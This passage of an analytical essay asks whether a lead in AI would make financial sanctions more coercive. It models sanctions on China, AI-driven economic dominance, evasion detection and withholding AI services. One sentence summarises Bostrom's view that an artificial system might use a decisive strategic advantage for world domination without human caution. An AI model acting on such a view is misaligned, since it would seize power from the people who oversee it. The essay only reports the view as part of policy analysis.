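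The cost to the senders also matters because it affects q, the chance that they lift the sanctions without a concession. Suppose sanctions did China's rulers 300 units of harm, Taiwan was worth 100 to them, and they saw a 50 percent chance that conceding would bring lasting relief. If they were sure the senders would never give up, conceding would spare them an expected 150 units of harm, so they should concede. If they saw a 30 percent chance that the senders would give up anyway, conceding would spare them only (50% − 30%) × 300 = 60 units more than holding out, so they should hold out. With these numbers, they should refuse to concede if q is above about 17 percent.

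Rare earths would matter most in a financial conflict by giving China reason to believe that the sanctioning countries would soon want a deal. Withholding them could idle car factories in Michigan and Bavaria, though it could not unfreeze China's reserves.

### Evidence that would help decide

Better data on Chinese banks would narrow the range for L. If the four largest banks handle much more than 39 percent of dollar trade, or if smaller banks would need at least a year to take over, full sanctions would hurt far more than the Atlantic Council expects.

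We would learn more from a limited demand on China than from any model. Washington wants China to stop buying Iranian oil, but it has mostly punished small refineries, ports and ships, and the German Marshall Fund found no mention of lower purchases in the documents from the September 2026 summit. If the Treasury threatened one of China's four largest banks over this trade and China ended the purchases within months, that would be strong evidence that financial pressure can move Beijing on matters of moderate importance. If China instead cut off magnet exports and the Treasury withdrew its threat, that would suggest China can deter such sanctions by retaliating. Neither result would settle what China would do over Taiwan.

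The expiry of the mineral truce's pauses in January 2027 will test China's ability to coerce other countries. If the United States lifts its new AI chip restrictions to keep magnets coming, it will have conceded something it values much more than a ten-point tariff. If Japan keeps its position on Taiwan through a second year of shortages, that would be evidence that China's physical leverage has the same limit as Western financial sanctions.

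## What an AI lead would add to financial power

The sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea came mainly from the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. Some writers think the leader in AI could end up producing most of the world's output. No country imposing sanctions has ever been that rich, so the leader's sanctions might work better than any before them. That would depend on how the leader became rich and what its money could buy.

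### From an AI lead to economic dominance

Most of these arguments start from the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises his view that an artificial system might not share the caution of human leaders, who rarely stake everything on such an advantage. The United States, for example, was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to make the Soviet Union obey. A state may therefore leave much of an enormous advantage unused.

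Later writers put more weight on economic growth. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that growth might reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would far outstrip their rivals' within a decade. He assumed that robots would do physical work too, and expected their factories to produce weapons on a huge scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also suggests that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness.

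*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely, partly through new weapons. It is much less clear how a state might do this peacefully. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the strategy, includes among its open questions how to gain and use such an advantage without violence.

The most developed economic argument is Tom Davidson's, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a leader could come to dominate without attacking anyone, and he calls his answers tentative. Once machines can do all cognitive and physical work, he argues, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

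Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The equation implies a growth rate of k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 percent and grows at 4. The larger country has 69 percent after ten years and 86 percent after 15. (Its output becomes infinite before year 17, so the equation can describe only part of the process.)

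The argument holds only if the leader or its bloc starts with more than half of world output, because countries that trade with one another grow together. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and he notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half. The leader must also be willing to lose some output for a while if it cuts back trade, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Above all, it must stop others from copying its technology, which he thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

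He expects copying partly because AI is worth most in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots then building more robots there. If one American company had a monopoly on the AI, it could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the factory owners might keep most of it. An AI leader could therefore earn much less than one would expect from its technology, and other countries would control the factories it relied on.

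Buying those factories would take more money than anyone has. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that bought $1 trillion of it could overtake everyone else only if its machines built more machines. If they doubled every month, the company would pass $400 trillion in nine months. He has estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans can. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, because AI might first greatly improve its own software.

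A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, worries less about copying, because once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, no employee knows the secrets and no human spy can join the team. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This is a large exception, because it leaves the leader itself open to sanctions.

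Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organisation RAND, models when a temporary lead grows and when it fades. In simplified form, one of its equations is

change in technology gap = head start + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two sides use AI, and β measures how much a country's AI improves through use. If λ is positive, better AI speeds up further AI development. If λ is negative, the follower tends to catch up. Chips and data centres limit how much AI each side can use, so physical production also matters in this model.

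Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with initial leads of 3 to 24 months. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the lead and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. A positive λ means that AI can accelerate its own progress. λ was positive in about five eighths of its range but in 96 percent of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, so most of the extreme results come from that assumption.

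Sytsma adds that describing such an economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance." The same caution applies to the other arguments, which explain how a country might produce far more than its rivals, mostly with robots, chips and factories, but don't show that it could make other states obey by controlling their payments. A country that outgrew the world in the way Aschenbrenner imagined could also build an overwhelming army, so its demands would not rest on money alone. A smaller lead might still make financial sanctions more effective.

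### Catching evasion

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury AI Strategy* lists detecting sanctions evasion among the department's current and planned uses of AI, with models that look for suspicious patterns in large volumes of transactions. But according to the department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, the office that runs American sanctions has a case-management system near the end of its life, while the annual rate of new sanctions has risen by more than 1,000 percent since 2001. The office asked for $3.7 million a year to speed up work on a replacement with "AI-enabled workflows".

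Banks do most of the sanctions screening, because the law requires them to compare every customer with the sanctions lists. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models that a bank can run on its own computers, using invented customers and Turkish variants of names. The models sent far fewer cases to senior reviewers than a fixed rule applying the same policy, but they let through about 2 percent of the listed people the rule had caught. The study concludes that a human should review the cases a model dismisses.

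*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests how well language models recognise when two records describe the same person or company. It leaves out people who alter their records to fool the model, so its results give little indication of how well AI would work against someone determined to evade sanctions.

Reducing false alarms could matter as much as catching more evaders. Suppose 1,000 of every million payments evade sanctions and a bank's software catches 900 of them. If the software also wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful payments, it raises almost 10,000 false alarms. If AI cuts that error rate to 0.1 percent, about 1,000 remain. The bank would then have less reason to drop every customer in a risky country, a practice known as de-risking.

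AI can also use evidence from outside the banks. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) uses satellite images to measure trade by sea, which could help when ships hide their positions. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Western firms largely reported obeying American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Their method can detect threats that governments never carried out, which most sanctions databases miss, so a sender could use it to learn which threats work.

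Sanctions evaders can use AI too, though there is little public evidence of how much they do. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists possible uses such as forging documents, splitting up transactions and misclassifying goods for customs. The firm got this list by asking an AI, so it isn't evidence that evaders have used AI in these ways.

Theft is a better documented danger. According to a report by two US House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), hackers breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with an AI tool that ran on a Chinese model. North Korea already earns billions from stealing cryptocurrency, and whoever was responsible for these breaches, tools like this could make theft easier.

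A government imposing sanctions can't analyse records it doesn't have. Russia and Iran still rely mainly on ordinary currency, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026), but much of that money now moves in rubles or yuan through banks that have no reason to share their data with Washington.

Detection also changes behaviour only when the evader has something to lose, so it would not deter the small Chinese refineries that buy Iranian oil. Large banks already give up such business when the risk is tiny. AI would make the most difference to those between these extremes. Suppose a trader in Dubai earns $2 million a year by sending chips to Russia and would lose $10 million if the Treasury caught him. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, his expected loss is $1 million and he should carry on, but a 40 percent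 chance raises it to $4 million and he should stop.

### Paying third countries to join

A richer AI leader could offer third countries more money to stop trading with the target, but the United States can already afford large payments. At its June 2026 level, the discount on Russian oil comes to about $53 billion a year. Paying Russia's customers that much to buy elsewhere would cost roughly 0.2 percent of American output.

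The harder problem is that Russia's customers would still need oil. Even if Washington paid India to stop buying from Russia, India would have to buy the same number of barrels from another country, and if Russia could not sell its oil to anyone else, the world price would rise. Compensating everyone for the higher price would cost far more than replacing the Russian discount. More wealth would help the sender pay that compensation, but only new production would remove the shortage.

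Payments also create bad incentives. The last few countries to leave the target's market can demand the most, because they could earn the most by staying. And if Washington pays countries to give up trade with Russia, other countries have a reason to start trading with Russia so that they can be paid to stop.

An AI leader could offer other countries more than money. Clayton and colleagues point out that a state gains power by supplying several things at once. China's Belt and Road programme combines loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods, so a borrower that defaults risks losing all of them. A country that relied on one supplier for credit, software and medical research would find it much harder to refuse that supplier's demands.

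Other powers can also bid for influence. *The Great Game*, a March 2026 working paper listed by GCAP, a research project on global capital flows, models two great powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over the rest of the world. If the two are about equally rich, a third country can play one off against the other. An extreme AI lead would let one outbid the other, which is probably the best argument that wealth would strengthen sanctions.

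Offering governments something in return for cutting trade with the target would work best on those that trade with it for profit. Turkey might give up some Russian trade for a good enough offer. China would be much harder to win over this way, because it has strategic reasons to keep Russia from losing. A government that expects to be the next target has even more reason to refuse.

### Withholding AI services

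American AI companies already turn away many Chinese customers. OpenAI took steps to block access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Neither company asked the Chinese government for anything in return, so these limits are closer to export controls than to coercion. But a government could impose similar limits and offer to lift them in exchange for a concession.

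The coverage formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a threat could hurt. Suppose a country spends 25 percent of its income on AI, far more than any does today, and the sender controls 70 percent of the supply. If σ, the ease of switching suppliers, is only 2 because the remaining models are poor substitutes, the loss is about 30 percent. If σ is 5, the loss is only 7.5 percent.

| Share of spending on AI | Share of supply the sender controls | Loss if σ = 2 | Loss if σ = 5 |
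|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 13% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 70% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 90% | 58% | 14% |

The formula exaggerates very large losses because it measures them in logarithms. In the 58 percent case, the country's income would actually buy about 44 percent less. The table still shows how much the damage depends on substitutes. A sender that controls 90 percent of supply with σ at 5 does less than half as much damage as one that controls 70 percent with σ at 2.

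The best evidence on substitutes comes from the House Homeland Security Committee's investigation, which found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's permission.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

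These companies could have bought the best American models but chose Chinese ones for some work. A company in Brazil or Russia that lost access to American AI could probably do the same, which suggests that σ is fairly high for this kind of work. But the evidence covers mostly routine tasks, such as customer assistance, coding and inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). If the most valuable uses of AI are designing drugs or running factories, and only the leader's models can do them well, σ could be much lower.

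Financial sanctions are especially hard to apply to open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so there was no payment to block. The sender's control of the supply is also easy to overestimate, because sales figures leave out free models. American models could account for 95 percent of a country's spending on AI while free models do half the work.

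The supply of free models might not last. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running the copy it already had, but that copy would gradually become outdated. China would still have its own newest models, so withholding AI services would work better against a small country than against the leader's main rival.

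Copying also weakens the sanction. The committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and replicate the models' capabilities. An American company that sells its AI widely abroad will find it hard to keep out every such buyer.

Chips may be a better chokepoint than models, because a free model is of little use without enough computers to run it. A summary of Sytsma's study *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a rival can match the leader's models without matching its economic results. If the leader and its allies controlled most advanced chips, they could limit how widely the target used AI. But this would be control over a manufactured good and would depend on the countries that own the factories.

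### Whether the lead would last long enough

Sanctions work slowly even when they succeed. Almost two years passed between the American law against Iran's central bank and the interim nuclear deal, and Russia has held out for more than four and a half years. An AI lead of a few months could disappear long before a target felt enough pressure to concede.

In some areas the lead is already that short. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity and some other areas of national security.

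A lead of a few months can be a large advantage if AI improves fast enough. If the follower is always six months behind and AI becomes twice as useful every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as useful as the follower's. If AI becomes twice as useful every month, they are 64 times as useful. This is why Aschenbrenner could think that a lead of only months might be decisive, and why the length of today's lead is a poor guide to how large the leader's advantage would be if progress were much faster.

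Turning better models into overwhelming wealth would take longer. In Sytsma's simulations with self-accelerating AI, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower, counting only the cases where it got that far. It took longer without self-acceleration. For most of that time, the leader would have to rely on sanctions while only somewhat richer than those who impose them today.

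Rivals would also have time to respond. Sytsma tested what happened if a follower began to obstruct a leader that had become five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its investment. A medium-strength effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 67 percent of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. Earlier action worked better. A government that believed these results would have good reason to act, possibly by force, before the leader became too strong.

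AI could at least help the Treasury publish sanctions regulations faster. In fiscal year 2025, its sanctions staff published 75 percent of the relevant regulations within four months of the order or law behind them. But AI can't make a target use up its savings or stockpiles any sooner. Even the 2026 naval blockade took time to reduce Iran's income.

### Whether past sanctions are a fair comparison

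People who expect AI to transform the world economy can argue that past sanctions are weak evidence of what an AI leader could do. The countries that imposed them were only moderately richer than the rest of the world and rarely controlled enough of a target's trade to coerce it. A target's losses rise steeply as control of its trade nears 100 percent, so failures at 80 percent coverage are a poor guide to what would happen at 99 percent.

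An AI leader could also exclude a country from growth that everyone else enjoyed, whereas existing sanctions take away part of what a country already has. Suppose the leader's partners grow by 30 percent a year and an excluded country by 3 percent. After five years, the partners' economies are 3.7 times their original size and the excluded country's is 1.16 times, which is 69 percent smaller than it could have been. By comparison, sanctions cost Russia perhaps 9 percent of its consumption.

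Even an extreme gap in wealth need not make rulers give up something they think keeps them in power, and North Korea is the best example. Its rulers have kept their weapons and their closed economy despite living for decades beside a South Korea that is more than 20 times as rich per person. Their government is unusual, though, and leaders who depend on rising incomes might behave differently.

More power also makes the leader's promises of relief less believable. Suppose an AI lead raises L, the loss that relief would end, from 100 to 400 in the bargaining condition. The target's rulers now expect the leader to make new demands every year, so they put the chance of lasting relief at 10 percent instead of 50 percent. The value to them of conceding then falls from 50 to 40.

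The leader could try to solve this by limiting itself. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state can gain by credibly restricting its use of coercion, for instance by accepting the rules of international organisations, because other countries then have less reason to try to depend less on it. That would help, but the leader would have to convince the target that it would still follow the rules once it was ten times as strong.

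Sceptics argue that a richer America would face the same limits, because past sanctions failed for reasons that wealth does not remove. Russia had its own arms factories, Iran found buyers in China, and the United States relaxed sanctions on Russian oil when its voters faced high fuel prices. *The Political Economy of Geoeconomic Power* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) also treats domestic politics as one of the factors that determine how much economic power a government can use abroad.

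The best answer to the sceptics is that some of these limits came from shortages that AI might end. A government whose machines produced abundant energy would not need to worry about losing Russian oil. The record partly supports this, since growing American oil production made it easier to cut off Iran's exports in 2018 and 2019. But the limit there was removed by higher oil production rather than by money. In 2026 the United States could have afforded to compensate drivers for higher fuel prices, but it eased the sanctions instead.

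The comparison with past sanctions is fairest if the leader gets rich from AI mainly by selling services, while other countries still make the goods it needs. The limits of those sanctions should then largely still apply. If AI also gives the leader abundant energy, robots and factories, past sanctions are a much weaker guide, but the leader would no longer be relying on finance.

AI could also strengthen the target's own production. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by doing more research at home. If open-weight models make such research cheaper, targets may find substitutes sooner than in the past. The substitutes would not have to be as good as the leader's products, because a government determined to hold out needs only enough to supply its army and feed its people.
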